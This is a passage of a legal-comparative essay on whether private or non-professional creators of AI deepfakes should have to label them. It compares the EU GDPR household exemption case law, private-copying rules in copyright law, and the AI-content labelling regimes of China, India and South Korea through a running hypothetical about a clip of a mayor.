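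A 2022 set of slides on privacy law by the Dutch law professor Gerrit-Jan Zwenne, *ontwikkelingen in privacywetgeving (AVG & UAVG)*, includes an example that Advocate General Michal Bobek, an adviser to the CJEU, used in 2021. Someone sits with four friends in a public place and makes an unflattering remark about a neighbour, using information that has just arrived by email. The question is whether that person suddenly has all the GDPR's rather heavy duties. The example exposes a weakness in the reasoning about public space in *Ryneš*. It is less damaging to the open-audience test, because four friends are not an indefinite number of people.

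In *Lindqvist*, the CJEU acknowledged that controllers' obligations are "many and significant" and required national courts to keep penalties proportionate, considering how long the breach lasted and how important protection was for the people concerned. Ryneš could rely on his legitimate interests, and Buivids on the rules for journalism. These safeguards help people who end up in court, but an ordinary person may remove a lawful post rather than find out whether they apply.

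The burden would be much lighter if lawmakers used the same test only to decide who must label a deepfake. Ana would have to add a caption, which takes a few seconds and requires no legal knowledge once she knows about the duty. She would not need to find a legal ground or send the mayor a privacy notice. The objection about impossible duties is therefore strong against the GDPR's treatment of individuals but fairly weak against a labelling rule with the same boundary.

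Enforcement is also difficult because authorities can examine only a small share of the photographs and videos that people post. The disputes that reach them may reflect personal conflicts more than the seriousness of the harm. The Czech authority acted after a suspect questioned Ryneš's camera, and the Gelderland case followed a family quarrel. Supporters can reply that a rule may still help someone who complains. The grandmother had refused several requests to delete the photographs, and the court order gave her daughter a remedy. This reply works better for privacy than for labelling, because a viewer whom Ana's clip deceives might have less reason to sue.

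Commentators also disagree about whether access settings reveal anything important. The Society for Computers and Law's commentary *Buivids* argues that the CJEU confused the subject of processing with its purpose in *Ryneš* and then extended the mistake to YouTube. Ryneš filmed a public space, but to protect his home. On this argument, a person can have a purely personal purpose even when the material comes from a public place or the public can see it.

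People can also be mistaken about their own settings. If Ana honestly believes that only friends can see her profile, the open-audience test may treat her like someone who posts publicly on purpose. A court could allow for this by reducing the penalty or giving her time to correct the setting. Even so, settings leave evidence that both sides can check, whereas a person can easily change their account of why they posted something. Settings also affect who sees the content, and viewers can be deceived whatever Ana intended.

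### Proposals to narrow the exemption for deepfakes

The open-audience test does not protect a person when someone makes a deepfake of them and keeps it at home. If a neighbour generates a humiliating video of Ana and shows it to nobody, the household exemption will usually apply. Ana then cannot use the GDPR to demand that the neighbour delete the video, even if she finds out about it and fears it will leak.

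In a 2021 study of deepfakes for the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, Bart van der Sloot, Yvette Wagensveld and Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg University discussed restricting the household exemption as one option for lawmakers. The exemption would then end when a deepfake is created rather than when it is published, so the person shown could have data protection rights before its creator showed it to anyone.

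The case for covering private deepfakes is that a right that begins at publication may begin too late, because the maker of a public deepfake can delete the original but not the copies. A deepfake can also place someone in a scene they never took part in and would have refused, whereas a family photograph usually records something they did. The person depicted may therefore have a strong interest in controlling a deepfake even when very few people see it.

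But if the restriction covered all deepfakes, Ana would become a controller by making a Christmas card for her parents, and would take on duties that critics already consider unsuitable for individuals. Enforcement would again mean searching private devices and messages. Private use is exempt from the whole GDPR, so narrowing the exemption would bring in far more than a right to deletion. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by covering only seriously harmful deepfakes, or by giving the person shown a right to deletion without imposing the other duties. Either would be easier to justify than ending the exemption for every private deepfake.

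### Whether the same test should govern the AI Act

Article 2(10) of the AI Act and the household exemption share the words "purely personal". In *Ryneš*, the CJEU relied on "purely" to read the household exemption narrowly, and a court could read the word similarly in a later EU law on a closely related subject. Lawmakers knew about the rulings when they drafted the AI Act and could have used different wording if they had wanted a different result.

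A consistent boundary would also make the law easier to follow, because people could learn one rule, that private-use exemptions end when strangers can see the content. At present, Ana's unpaid public post about the mayor can fall outside the GDPR's household exemption while the Commission treats her as a private user under the AI Act. The mayor may then have data protection rights against her, but viewers do not get a label. The Commission's abandoned draft moved partly toward such a boundary.

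The strongest argument against applying the data protection case law to the AI Act is that the two laws regulate different things. Data protection law regulates processing, which the directive expressly defined to include "dissemination or otherwise making available", so Lindqvist's publication was itself a regulated act. The AI Act instead ties the labelling duty to the use of an AI system. A judge who applied *Lindqvist* without allowing for this difference would be treating publication as use, which the AI Act does not clearly do.

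The reasons for a narrow reading differ too. The CJEU interpreted the household exemption strictly to protect the privacy of people whose data others handle. A deepfake label mainly protects viewers and requires the speaker to add something to their own speech. A court could still read the AI Act's exemption strictly, since the Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, but it would have to explain why viewers' interests justify that reading. The word "non-professional" also points more directly to work and income than "household" does, and Article 3(4) omits the word "purely".

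The *Ryneš* reasoning about public space would fit the AI Act particularly badly. If the homeowner's camera in the Commission's facial recognition example also covered the footpath, then under *Ryneš*, the household exemption would not cover that camera. Applying the same result to the AI Act could make many people with AI-equipped doorbells count as deployers, even though they published nothing.

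A narrower transfer is possible. Both exemptions cover what people do "in the course of" an activity, and an activity can include more than a single act. If Ana generates the clip to post it publicly, she uses the AI system in the course of an activity directed at strangers from the start. The CJEU's emphasis on purpose in *Jehovan todistajat* supports this approach, and the result is close to the test Block proposed.

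The hard case is a clip that Ana makes for her family and decides a week later to publish herself. The open-audience test would end her exemption when she publishes it, but the AI Act's focus on use makes it difficult to impose a duty on her retrospectively. A court could avoid this by treating creation and publication as parts of one activity, though this becomes less convincing as the interval grows. Judges therefore have good grounds in existing case law to reject the Commission's reading for deepfakes that people make to publish, but weaker grounds for those that people only later decide to publish.

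## The view that a private copy loses its protection when it is put to another use

If Ana makes a clip for her family and publishes it a week later, the case is hard to decide under the open-audience test but easier under copyright law. Copyright exempts a particular copy for a particular use, so posting the clip can be unlawful even if making it was lawful, and a court does not have to decide what kind of activity she was engaged in when she made it. In most of the laws below, the original copying stays lawful after the clip is posted, but in Australia the later use can make it unlawful from the start.

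### Copying is exempt but publishing is not

Copyright gives the owner of a work several separate rights. One covers copying, and another covers communication to the public, which includes broadcasting the work or posting it online. The private copying exception limits only the right over copying.

Synodinou (2019) recounts in *Lawfulness for Users in European Copyright Law* that fifty years ago, copyright law rarely dealt with uses unless they were both commercial and public, and could not realistically control what people did in private. Lawmakers therefore had little reason to define private copying. The private-use exemption for AI content rests partly on the same difficulty of controlling private behavior.

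The EU rule, Article 5(2)(b) of the 2001 Copyright Directive, covers copies that an individual makes "for private use and for ends that are neither directly nor indirectly commercial". Member states can choose whether to have such an exception, but if they do, copyright owners must receive fair compensation. The AI Act's exemption has no similar condition, so nobody is compensated for Ana's freedom from labelling.

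The CJEU confirmed the limits of the private copying exception on 16 April 2026. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception* (Golunova, 2026) describes the dispute, in which two Dutch foundations wanted the computer makers HP and Dell to pay for the offline copies that streaming services let subscribers keep in an app. The CJEU held that the exception never covers communication to the public, and that offering such copies is communication to the public. Even if a national court treated the offline copy as a reproduction, the subscriber would not have made it, because the streaming company holds the source.

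An exception that lets Ana copy a film for herself does not cover posting it later. Whether the posting also affects the earlier copying depends on national law.

### What happens to a copy that leaves private use

German law bans the later use of a private copy. Section 53(1) of the German Copyright Act, in the English translation from juris, allows people to make single copies for private use. Under section 53(6), these copies "may neither be distributed nor communicated to the public". Someone who posts a copy a year after making it infringes by posting it, but nothing in the wording makes the earlier copying unlawful. This does not apply to someone who planned to post the copy all along, because that copy was never for private use. The ban does not mention the maker, so it also binds anyone else who obtains the copy.

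British law can turn a lawful private copy into an infringing one. Section 70 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lets people record a broadcast at home to watch at a more convenient time. If the recording is "subsequently dealt with", the law treats it as an infringing copy "for the purposes of that dealing". Dealing means selling the recording, hiring it out, offering it for sale or hire, or communicating it to the public, but not lending it to a neighbour. If the dealing infringes copyright, the recording counts as infringing "for all subsequent purposes". Making the recording was lawful, but anyone who buys it after an infringing sale has an infringing copy.

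For a few months from 1 October 2014, section 28B of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gave the United Kingdom a wider exception, for copies of things that people already owned, such as music on CD. It also covered copies in online storage, provided that only the individual and the storage company could reach them. Anyone who gave such a copy to another person, except privately and temporarily, infringed copyright, and the copy was "for all purposes subsequently treated as an infringing copy". The same happened to a copy that people kept after giving away the original. The word "subsequently" means that the loss of protection was not retrospective. The person who transferred a copy was liable for the transfer, but the copy remained an infringing copy whoever held it.

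The High Court ended this exception in 2015 for a reason unrelated to later use. *Legislation to introduce copyright exception law with no accompanying levy scheme* (Wilkins, 2015) reports the 19 June judgment that found the exception unlawful. The government had offered copyright owners no compensation because it expected the harm to them to be zero or minimal, and according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the evidence did not justify that expectation. On 17 July the court quashed the exception for the future but declined to rule on whether it had been void from the beginning, so it was unclear whether people who had copied their CDs in those nine and a half months had done so lawfully.

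Australia has the harshest rule. Section 111 of its Copyright Act also allows people to record broadcasts to watch later, but the exemption "is taken never to have applied" if the recording is sold, hired out, shown in public, broadcast, or "distributed for the purpose of trade or otherwise". According to the Queensland Law Handbook (2026), both making the recording and the later dealing then infringe copyright. People may still lend the recording to members of their family or household for private and domestic use.

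This rule is retrospective, and it can reach people who only recorded a programme, because the clause does not specify who must do the distributing. Under a literal reading, Ana loses her exemption for making a recording if she lends it to her cousin and he sells it. A court might hesitate to go that far, but the clause has no exception for a maker who knew nothing about the sale.

Canada makes later conduct a condition of the exemption. Under section 29.22 of the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), private copying is lawful if, among other things, the person "does not give the reproduction away" and uses the copy only for their own private purposes. People who give away or sell the original must first destroy their copies. The section doesn't specify whether a person who gives a copy away loses the exemption from that day or from the start. Because the copying is lawful only if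 the person keeps the copy, a court could find that it infringed copyright from the start, though the text is much less explicit than Australia's. The condition about gifts binds only the person who made the copy, and that person hasn't given it away if someone steals it.

Canada also has a rule, section 29.21, that works almost the other way round. It lets individuals use published material in a new work of their own and have an intermediary, such as a video site, share it with the public. The exemption still applies after publication if the use is solely non-commercial, the person had reasonable grounds to think the source material was lawful, the new work does not substantially harm the market for the old one, and the person mentions the source where reasonable. If the use becomes commercial, the exemption no longer covers it, but nothing in the section suggests that earlier non-commercial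 use becomes unlawful. The exemption protects only the individual and any household members they authorise, so a stranger who reposts the work needs a separate justification.

Section 29.21 may be the most useful of these models for AI content. It lets private people publish if they include a short disclosure. A similar labelling rule would let Ana post her clip of the mayor to the whole town if she mentioned that AI had made it.

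Australian lawmakers have recently limited the remedies for some copyright infringements without making the infringing use lawful. According to Sprintlaw's *Copyright Amendment Act 2026*, a court must not award damages if a defendant meets the conditions of a new section 116AAE, though it may order a reasonable payment. It cannot order even that payment if the use was solely private and domestic and the defendant promptly stopped. A labelling law could similarly waive the fine for people who add a missing caption soon after someone points it out.

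### Cases at the boundary

The best-known attempt to defend mass sharing as private copying failed in the United States in 2001. Napster's software let people search the music files on one another's computers and download them directly. US law has no general exception for private copying, so the company argued that its users were making fair use of the music, partly because some of them only wanted to use another computer to access songs they already owned. US courts had accepted similar arguments for home video recorders and portable music players.

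In *A&M Records v. Napster*, a federal appeals court refused to treat file sharing like copying with a video recorder or portable player. Those devices exposed the copy only to the person who made it, whereas a song listed on Napster immediately became available to millions of other people. The court held that a personal reason for copying could not excuse copying that also distributed the music. It also regarded the users' copying as commercial, although they sold nothing, because they were getting for free music they would ordinarily have had to buy. The European Commission's economic-benefit test for the AI Act is much narrower. Someone who makes a one-off deepfake to avoid paying an actor would probably still be exempt.

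A British internet café that burned music onto CDs for its customers invoked section 70, relying on the customers' private purposes. Swan Turton's *Sony v Easyinternetcafe* reports that the judge refused to treat an "extensive business operation" as private or domestic use, because the café made the copies to sell them for £5 a disc.

The Australian telecoms company Optus made a more sophisticated version of the same argument. Its TV Now service recorded free television programmes at subscribers' request, and subscribers watched the recordings on their own devices. In *National Rugby League Investments Pty Limited v Singtel Optus Pty Ltd* (2012), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia decided who had made the recordings. As Simpsons' *Rights holders defeat Optus in TV Now appeal* explains, they held that either Optus alone or Optus and the subscriber together had made them, and that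 Optus could not rely on section 111 in either case.

The CJEU reached a similar result in *VCAST* in 2017. VCAST received Italian television channels through its own antennas and recorded the programmes its customers chose, saving them in the customers' online storage. Italian law allowed private copying, and the customers were private individuals. But VCAST also gave them access to the programmes it copied, which was a communication to the public that needed the broadcasters' permission. The exception therefore could not cover a commercial service that took such an active part.

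These rulings are consistent with the AI Act, which does not extend Ana's exemption to the company behind her video tool. They are less helpful for deciding whether Ana herself is exempt, because the courts in *Optus* and *VCAST* mainly considered the services.

People who spread a clip often got it from a public source, which raises the separate question of whether reposting public material needs permission. In *Renckhoff* (CJEU, 2018), a photographer had allowed a travel website to publish his picture of Córdoba. A German school pupil downloaded it for a presentation and credited the website, and the school later put her presentation on its own site. Although anyone could already see the picture for free, the CJEU held that posting it on another website was a new communication to the public and needed the photographer's permission.

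The judges worried that the owner would lose control of the picture. A linked picture disappears when its owner removes the original, but a reposted copy stays online. They also reasoned that the photographer had agreed to show his picture only to the travel site's visitors. On this reasoning, each new posting needs its own justification. Similarly, the CJEU refused to exempt personal data merely because the media had already published them. A labelling rule built on *Renckhoff* would apply separately to each person who uploads the clip, however many people had already seen it.

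Under CJEU case law, a copy can also fall outside the private-copying exception because of its source, even if the person who made it never shows it to anyone. The court's 2014 ruling in *ACI Adam* concerned Dutch law, which allowed private copying even from unlawful sources such as pirated downloads. The court held that the EU exception did not cover such copies, because accepting them would encourage the circulation of pirated works and reduce lawful sales.

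German law softens this result for people who cannot tell where a file came from. In juris's English translation, section 53(1) rules out copying from a source that was "obviously" produced unlawfully, but it does not apply the word "obviously" to sources unlawfully made available to the public. The distinction would matter to any rule for AI content that bound later viewers, because they often cannot check how a clip was made.

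### Levies and platform licences

Copyright owners can rarely catch people copying at home, and few countries want them to search. Many European countries instead charge a levy on copying equipment. In Germany, section 54 entitles authors to payment from the makers, importers and traders of devices and storage media that people use for permitted copying. The amount depends on how much people use each type of device to make such copies. Only a collecting society, an organisation that manages rights for many owners, can claim the money, and every rightholder then receives an equitable share. A company that fails to report its imports properly may have to pay double.

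Telif Akademi, a copyright education site of Turkey's culture ministry, summarises a case in which the Dutch supreme court asked the CJEU who owes the compensation that the levy funds. The CJEU answered that the person who makes the private copy is responsible in principle, but that countries may charge the companies that supply the equipment because those companies can add the cost to the price. In the earlier *Padawan* case, it had ruled that countries cannot apply the levy indiscriminately to equipment that is clearly for professional use.

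Individuals therefore pay a small amount when they buy a phone or a hard drive, and nobody inspects what they copy. This answers the privacy objection well, but it also charges people who never copy anything. The CJEU accepted that imprecision only within limits. According to IPPT's *ACI v Thuiskopie* (2014), a report of the *ACI Adam* judgment, a levy that also covered copies from unlawful sources would indirectly penalise every buyer of the equipment, including people who copied only from lawful sources.

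A levy on AI tools would be easy to collect because there are relatively few providers, but it would not inform people as a label does. The money could compensate a musician for copies she cannot trace, but it would not help 30 parents who wrongly believe that the swimming pool is closed.

Article 17 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) covers public posts on services whose main purposes include storing large amounts of copyright material uploaded by users and organising and promoting it for profit. Under paragraph 1, the service itself communicates a work to the public when it gives people access to an upload, so it needs a licence. Under paragraph 2, that licence also covers the users who upload the work, if they are not acting commercially or if "their activity does not generate significant revenues".

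Suppose a platform has a licence for a singer's catalogue and Ana uploads a home video with one of the songs in the background. She has communicated the song to the public, and the private copying exception does not protect her. The platform's licence does, even if she has no contract with the singer and does not know the licence exists.

A platform without a licence is liable unless it can show that it made best efforts to get one and to keep out works that the owners had identified, and that it acted quickly when owners complained. The rules are lighter for small services in their first three years. Paragraph 7 protects users who upload quotations, criticism, reviews, caricature, parody or pastiche, so Ana could still post a parody even if the platform had no licence for the material she was mocking. Section 51a of the German Copyright Act has a similar exception for parody, and neither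 exception depends on privacy.

Article 17 uses money to separate ordinary users from businesses, as the Commission's test for the AI Act does, but its threshold is more generous to users. An account that earns €10 a month may be professional under the Commission's test because the income is regular, but its revenue is hardly "significant" under Article 17. Under the AI Act, an unpaid user who posts a deepfake doesn't have to label it, and nobody else has to either, whereas Article 17 moves the duty to get permission to the platform. Whether platforms should also take over labelling is part of the wider argument about the duties of platforms and tool makers.

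### The mayor video as a private copy

Ana generated the mayor video from a description, so it is not a private copy of anything. Suppose instead that the video is someone else's copyrighted film, and that Ana's copy met the conditions of each law when she made it. She sends the copy to the family chat, her cousin forwards it to the neighbourhood group, and a member posts it publicly.

| Law | When the protection first fails | Does Ana's original copying become unlawful? |
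|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 53(6) | Probably when the cousin forwards it to 200 people, mostly strangers | No |
| UK, section 70 | When someone communicates it to the public | No |
| UK, section 28B (2014–15) | When Ana gives relatives a copy to keep | No |
| Australia, section 111 | Possibly when Ana sends it to relatives | Yes |
| Canada, section 29.22 | Probably when Ana sends it to relatives | Possibly |

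These answers are inferences from the wording, and digital files make them less certain. The British and Australian clauses on recording broadcasts suit a tape that passes from hand to hand. When Ana sends a file, she keeps her copy and her relatives get new ones, which need their own exemption. Section 70 covers a recording that someone makes at home to watch later, but probably not copies for five other people. Australia's allowance for family members covers loans, and sending a file in a chat is not much like lending. The family chat may therefore already be too public for the copyright exemptions, even though it remains exempt under both the Commission's test and the open-audience test.

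Anyone who later posts, shows or copies the film is responsible for their own acts. The group member who posts it needs permission or a platform licence that covers the posting. If the broadcaster then downloads the film and shows it, *Renckhoff* suggests that the earlier posting is no defence. A neighbour who saves the film from an unauthorised public post cannot rely on the EU's private copying exception, because *ACI Adam* limits that exception to copies from lawful sources. Ana's relatives might have been free to copy the film from such a source.

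The German and British approach gives sensible results when applied to labels. Ana could make the clip for her family without a caption, and whoever later showed it to the public would have to add one. If Ana posted it herself, the duty would begin at that point, and her earlier use would stay exempt. Courts would not have to treat making the clip and posting it a week later as a single activity. But lawmakers would first have to regulate publication as well as the use of an AI system.

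The Australian approach would be much harder to defend. It would put Ana in breach for an unlabelled joke because someone else had leaked it. In copyright, retroactively treating the original copying as an infringement at least gives the owner another claim. Deciding afterwards that Ana committed a breach in her family chat does not help viewers who have already been deceived, and she could have avoided the breach only by labelling everything she made.

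### Where the comparison fails

If a private copy leaks, the copyright owner can demand its removal, sue for damages, sell a licence or decide that the leak is good publicity. Many private uses are tolerable in practice because owners can ignore the ones that do them no harm. By contrast, a labelling duty protects viewers, and neither the mayor nor any single viewer can waive it for the rest.

No one has a strong reason to enforce it, either. Copyright's system works partly because well-funded owners, such as film studios, may lose sales when copies spread and can employ people to look for them. The parents who cancelled swimming lessons each lost a little, and some may never find out that the video was fake. A public authority would have to act for them, which again raises the problem of an authority tracing a clip through private chats.

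The compensation condition does not carry over to AI content rules either. In EU law, private copying can harm a copyright owner even if the copy never leaves the house, because the person might otherwise have bought a second copy. When five relatives watch a deepfake they know is fake, nobody is deceived, so there is no such loss to compensate until it spreads. This makes the case for exempting private AI content stronger than the case for exempting private copying.

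Copyright law is in one respect harsher than a labelling law needs to be. People who lose the private copying exception usually need the owner's permission to put things right, and the owner may refuse or charge more than they can afford, whereas adding a caption requires nobody's consent. Lawmakers could therefore end a labelling exemption earlier than a copying exemption without placing as heavy a burden on private people.

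A more serious difficulty is that later users may not know the video is fake. The group member who posts a feature film can guess that someone owns it, and copyright law can hold them responsible for posting it without permission because they know, at the very least, that they did not make it. The same person may watch Ana's clip and believe that the mayor is closing the pool. A duty to label the clip cannot work the same way. It would have to depend on what the person knew or should have noticed, or on a mark that stayed in the file after it left Ana's phone.

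## The view that everyone who posts AI content should declare it

China and India expect people who post AI content on a large public platform to declare it, even if they earn nothing from it. If Ana lived in either country, whoever posted her clip of the mayor publicly would be expected to declare it. Under China's rules, at least, she could keep the clip in the family chat without declaring anything. South Korea places the duty on businesses instead.

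### China's measures, article by article

Four Chinese agencies issued the labelling measures on 7 March 2025, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), and they took effect on 1 September 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

Article 3 covers AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Unlike the EU's definition of a deepfake, it includes content that could not deceive anyone. It distinguishes "explicit labels", which people can perceive, from "implicit labels" in the file's data. These correspond to labels and marks respectively.

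Articles 4 and 5 concern the company that runs the AI tool. The company must add a visible label if its service falls under Article 17 of China's 2022 rules on synthetic media. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* explains that Article 17 applies where the public is likely to be confused. If users can download the content, the downloaded file must contain the label too. The company must also put a mark in the file's metadata, with its name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

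Article 10 requires any user who publishes AI-generated content through an online platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. It has no exception for unpaid posts, small accounts or satire. It also does not repeat the condition about public confusion, so a hobbyist who posts an AI-written poem has to declare it.

The measures do not define "publish". A post on a public account clearly counts, and a message to five relatives probably does not. Ana's neighbourhood group of 200 people is as hard to classify here as under the EU's open-audience test.

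Article 6 requires platforms to check what people post. The wording of the notice they add depends on the evidence:

- If the file's metadata contains a mark, the notice must state that the content is AI-generated.
- If the platform finds no mark but the user declares the content, the notice must state that it *might* be AI-generated.
- If the platform finds no mark and the user declares nothing, but the platform detects a label or other traces of AI, the notice must describe the content as *suspected* of being AI-generated.

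In each case, the platform also adds its own name or code and a new reference number to the metadata. This could help the next platform recognise a clip that has lost its original mark. It could also cause trouble for someone whose genuine video is wrongly flagged by a detector, because other platforms may then suspect the video too. The measures contain no procedure for challenging such a notice.

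Article 7 requires app stores to ask whether an app offers generative AI and to check its labelling materials. Article 13 leaves penalties to existing laws. When enforcement began, companies including the AI developer DeepSeek and the social media platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

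### How a user can get an unlabelled file

Under Article 9, Ana could ask the company behind her video tool for a copy without a visible label. The company may agree if its service agreement clearly sets out her labelling obligations and her responsibility for how she uses the file. The company must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The article does not require her to give a reason or to be a professional.

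Article 9 removes only the visible label. The mark that Article 5 requires should still be in the metadata, so a platform could recognise the clip as AI-generated even if the person posting it didn't declare it.

The arrangement works best if Ana posts the clip herself, because she has accepted responsibility for it. If her cousin posts it, he has accepted no such responsibility, and her agreement with the company does not bind him. The logs might help an authority trace the clip to her, but six months is a short time to keep them when people can keep the clip for years. If the clip resurfaces before an election two years later, the company may have lawfully deleted the logs.

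### India's declaration before upload

India published its rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force ten days later. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued the official text, *सूचना प्रौद्योगिकी (मध्यवर्ती दिशानिर्देश और डिजिटल मीडिया आचार संहिता) संशोधन नियम, 2026* (2026), which includes an English version. It amends the country's 2021 rules for intermediaries, the online services that carry or store other people's content.

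Rule 2(1)(wa) defines synthetic content more narrowly than China does. It covers sound and pictures that a computer has made or altered, that appear real, and that show a person or event in a way people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one. Ana's clip fits this definition, but an AI-written poem does not. The rule also excludes three kinds of work:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, that does not materially change the meaning of the original
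- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, teaching materials and research, including hypothetical examples, unless it produces a false document or record
- changes made solely to improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the original.

Rule 4(1A) contains the declaration requirement and applies to "significant social media intermediaries". The threshold for that category is five million registered users in India, according to *Proposed Rules for AI-Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns*, an analysis by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Before such a platform displays or publishes anything, it must "require users to declare whether such information is synthetically generated", use technical measures to verify the answer, and label the content if the answer or the check shows that it is synthetic.

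India's rules therefore place the legal duty on the platform, which has to obtain an answer from the user, whereas China's Article 10 binds the person posting more directly. In a second analysis, *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes*, Nishith Desai Associates expects platforms to write the declaration into their terms of use and treat a false one as a breach, for which users could lose their accounts. Someone who posts Ana's clip on a small local forum would not have to make this declaration.

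The government has also put pressure on platforms in 2026. MediaNama (2026) reports that at a closed-door meeting on 25 February, the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, told platforms they should have started changing their products when the draft rules came out in October 2025. In August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might separately introduce a rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action.

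### Private and unpublished material in India

JurisHour, an Indian legal news site, reported that the obligations in the October 2025 draft applied only to AI content that was publicly available or published. The final rules contain no express exemption for private material, and parts of them reach further than the draft.

Rule 3(3) applies to any intermediary whose service can be used for activities such as creating, transmitting or sharing synthetic content. Nishith Desai Associates point out that the draft covered only services for creating or altering such content, and that the new wording could include messaging and cloud storage services. If so, the service that carries Ana's family chat might have to make sure the clip has a label before any stranger sees it.

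The same rule restricts what people can make. Services must take technical measures to stop users creating unlawful synthetic content, including content that falsely depicts a real person's statements "in a manner that is likely to deceive". A realistic clip of a mayor announcing the closure of a pool could meet that description. The tool might then block Ana's request, even though she only wanted to amuse five relatives who would know it was a joke, because an automated filter can't determine who will watch the clip.

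India imposes a duty at upload but has no clear private-use exemption. Rule 4(1A) applies only once someone uploads content, while rule 3(3) can apply as soon as someone creates it.

### South Korea's duties on businesses

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires businesses that offer generative AI products or services to tell users in advance that the product or service runs on AI, and to indicate that the output is AI-generated. If the output is hard to distinguish from reality, the business must make clear that the output is AI-generated.

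The Act treats people who only receive such a product or service as users and gives them no duty to label, so Ana could post her clip publicly without declaring it. This seems to hold even if she makes videos for a living with someone else's tool, though in the EU that would make her a deployer.

A month before the Act took effect, the government announced plans to change other laws so that people who make and post AI-generated advertisements would have to label them. The requirement would apply to an influencer who uses an AI-generated doctor to promote a face cream, but not to Ana's joke, because she is not advertising anything.

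### Why the duty might begin at upload

The audience's need for a label does not depend on whether the person posting makes money. When Ana's hobby account has 100,000 followers and no income, the European Commission's test does not require a label, but a duty to declare AI content at upload would apply from her first post. Krishnan, in remarks carried by LexisNexis, said that a label tells people the content is AI-generated and gives them the chance to examine it.

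This rule also works well when a clip changes hands. A political party that used Ana's leaked clip in an online campaign video would have to declare it under a rule like China's Article 10, although it might have no such duty under the AI Act. As with the German and British approach to private copies, the leak would create no duty for Ana, who would have to declare the clip only if she published it herself.

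The person who posts AI content is also well placed to declare it. In the Chinese law article *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, Liu and Ma (2025) argue that users of generative AI should generally have to label content and review the results, because their instructions and choice of setting strongly influence the risk. They would add further disclosure duties for commercial services. Their argument about users' influence is persuasive when the person posting also made the content, but much less so when that person found it in a group chat.

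A duty at upload is also easier to enforce than a duty at creation, because the platform can ask users whether content is AI-generated when they post it. But Article 10 covers online publication, so a broadcaster that shows the clip only on television would need a separate rule.

### Compelled disclosure and the identity of speakers

Ticking a box to declare a clip is a small burden for Ana. But a caption can spoil a joke, and China's Article 10, unlike the AI Act, has no lighter disclosure rule for satire.

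The check before publication is a heavier burden. LiveLaw's *Balancing Urgency And Liberty* warns that India's rules may move towards prior restraint, which means restricting speech before it is published, because private companies would have to clear content first. In NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users*, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objects that the ban on deceptive depictions could catch satire and political commentary. A rule that only required labels would avoid most of this second problem, because satire and commentary could still be published.

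The disclosure of users' identities is a more serious concern. Under India's rule 3(1)(ca), a user who breaks the ban on unlawful synthetic content may have their identity disclosed to a complainant who is a victim or acts for one. The foundation describes this as mandatory. The text provides only that a breach "may lead to" disclosure "in accordance with applicable law", but it does not require a court order. *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules*, from the digital rights organisation SFLC.in, objects that the rules prescribe no procedure. *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*, from the human rights group WITNESS, adds that users get no notice and cannot contest the disclosure, which could expose journalists who depend on anonymity.

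A missing label alone might have similar consequences. Rule 3(1)(cb) also requires intermediaries to act on breaches involving lawful synthetic content, using the same list of measures, which includes suspending accounts and disclosing identities. Disclosure would still require a victim, so Ana is unlikely to be named for an unlabelled video of a dancing cat, though the mayor would have a better claim to disclosure.

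Marks can also help identify people. In both countries, the metadata identifies the service that made the file, not the user. But WITNESS notes that India's rules don't prevent the government from making a company link the identifier to an account. Chinese regulators openly say that labelling is meant for tracing as well as alerting viewers, according to an official explanation reposted on zgm.cn. A duty to declare AI content wouldn't require tracing, because the platform could show viewers that a clip is AI-generated without recording who generated it.

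### Too many labels

A platform that fears penalties has a reason to label anything doubtful. In India, a platform that knowingly permits unlabelled synthetic content is deemed to have failed in its duties and risks losing its legal protection for what users post. Nishith Desai Associates expect some platforms to over-label in response, which could lead viewers to ignore the labels. WITNESS report that detection tools have significant error rates and could flag genuine footage of human rights abuses as synthetic. A wrong label may harm someone who has filmed police violence more than a missing label harms Ana's neighbours.

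China's "suspected" notice conveys uncertainty more accurately than a plain statement that content is AI-generated. But viewers may not notice the difference, and a witness who posts genuine content would still have to overcome the suspicion.

India dropped a proposal that labels cover at least 10% of the picture, but later considered making them more persistent. Chambers' *India Tightens Oversight on AI-Generated Content Under IT Rules* describes a proposal dated 21 April 2026, which was open for comment until 7 May. According to SFLC.in, it would replace "prominent visibility" with a label that stays clearly visible throughout the content. That would help people who start watching halfway through, but it would also make a mistaken label harder to overlook.

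### People who post someone else's clip

The four sets of rules treat the group member who posts Ana's clip, believing it to be real, as follows:

| Rule | Must the group member declare the clip? | Does honest ignorance excuse them? |
|---|---|---|
| China, Article 10 | Yes | The article has no such exception |
| India, rule 4(1A) | On a large platform, they must answer its question | The rule does not address it |
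| South Korea, Article 31 | No | No duty to excuse |
| EU, Article 50(4) | No, because they are not a deployer | No duty to excuse |

Article 10 of China's rules bans people from *maliciously* deleting or altering labels, but its requirement to declare AI content doesn't mention intent. On a literal reading, the group member therefore breaks the rule by posting the clip in good faith without declaring it. Whether an authority could punish that mistake depends on the other laws that Article 13 refers to. If the clip still has its mark, the platform should label it anyway, and the missing declaration will matter little to viewers.

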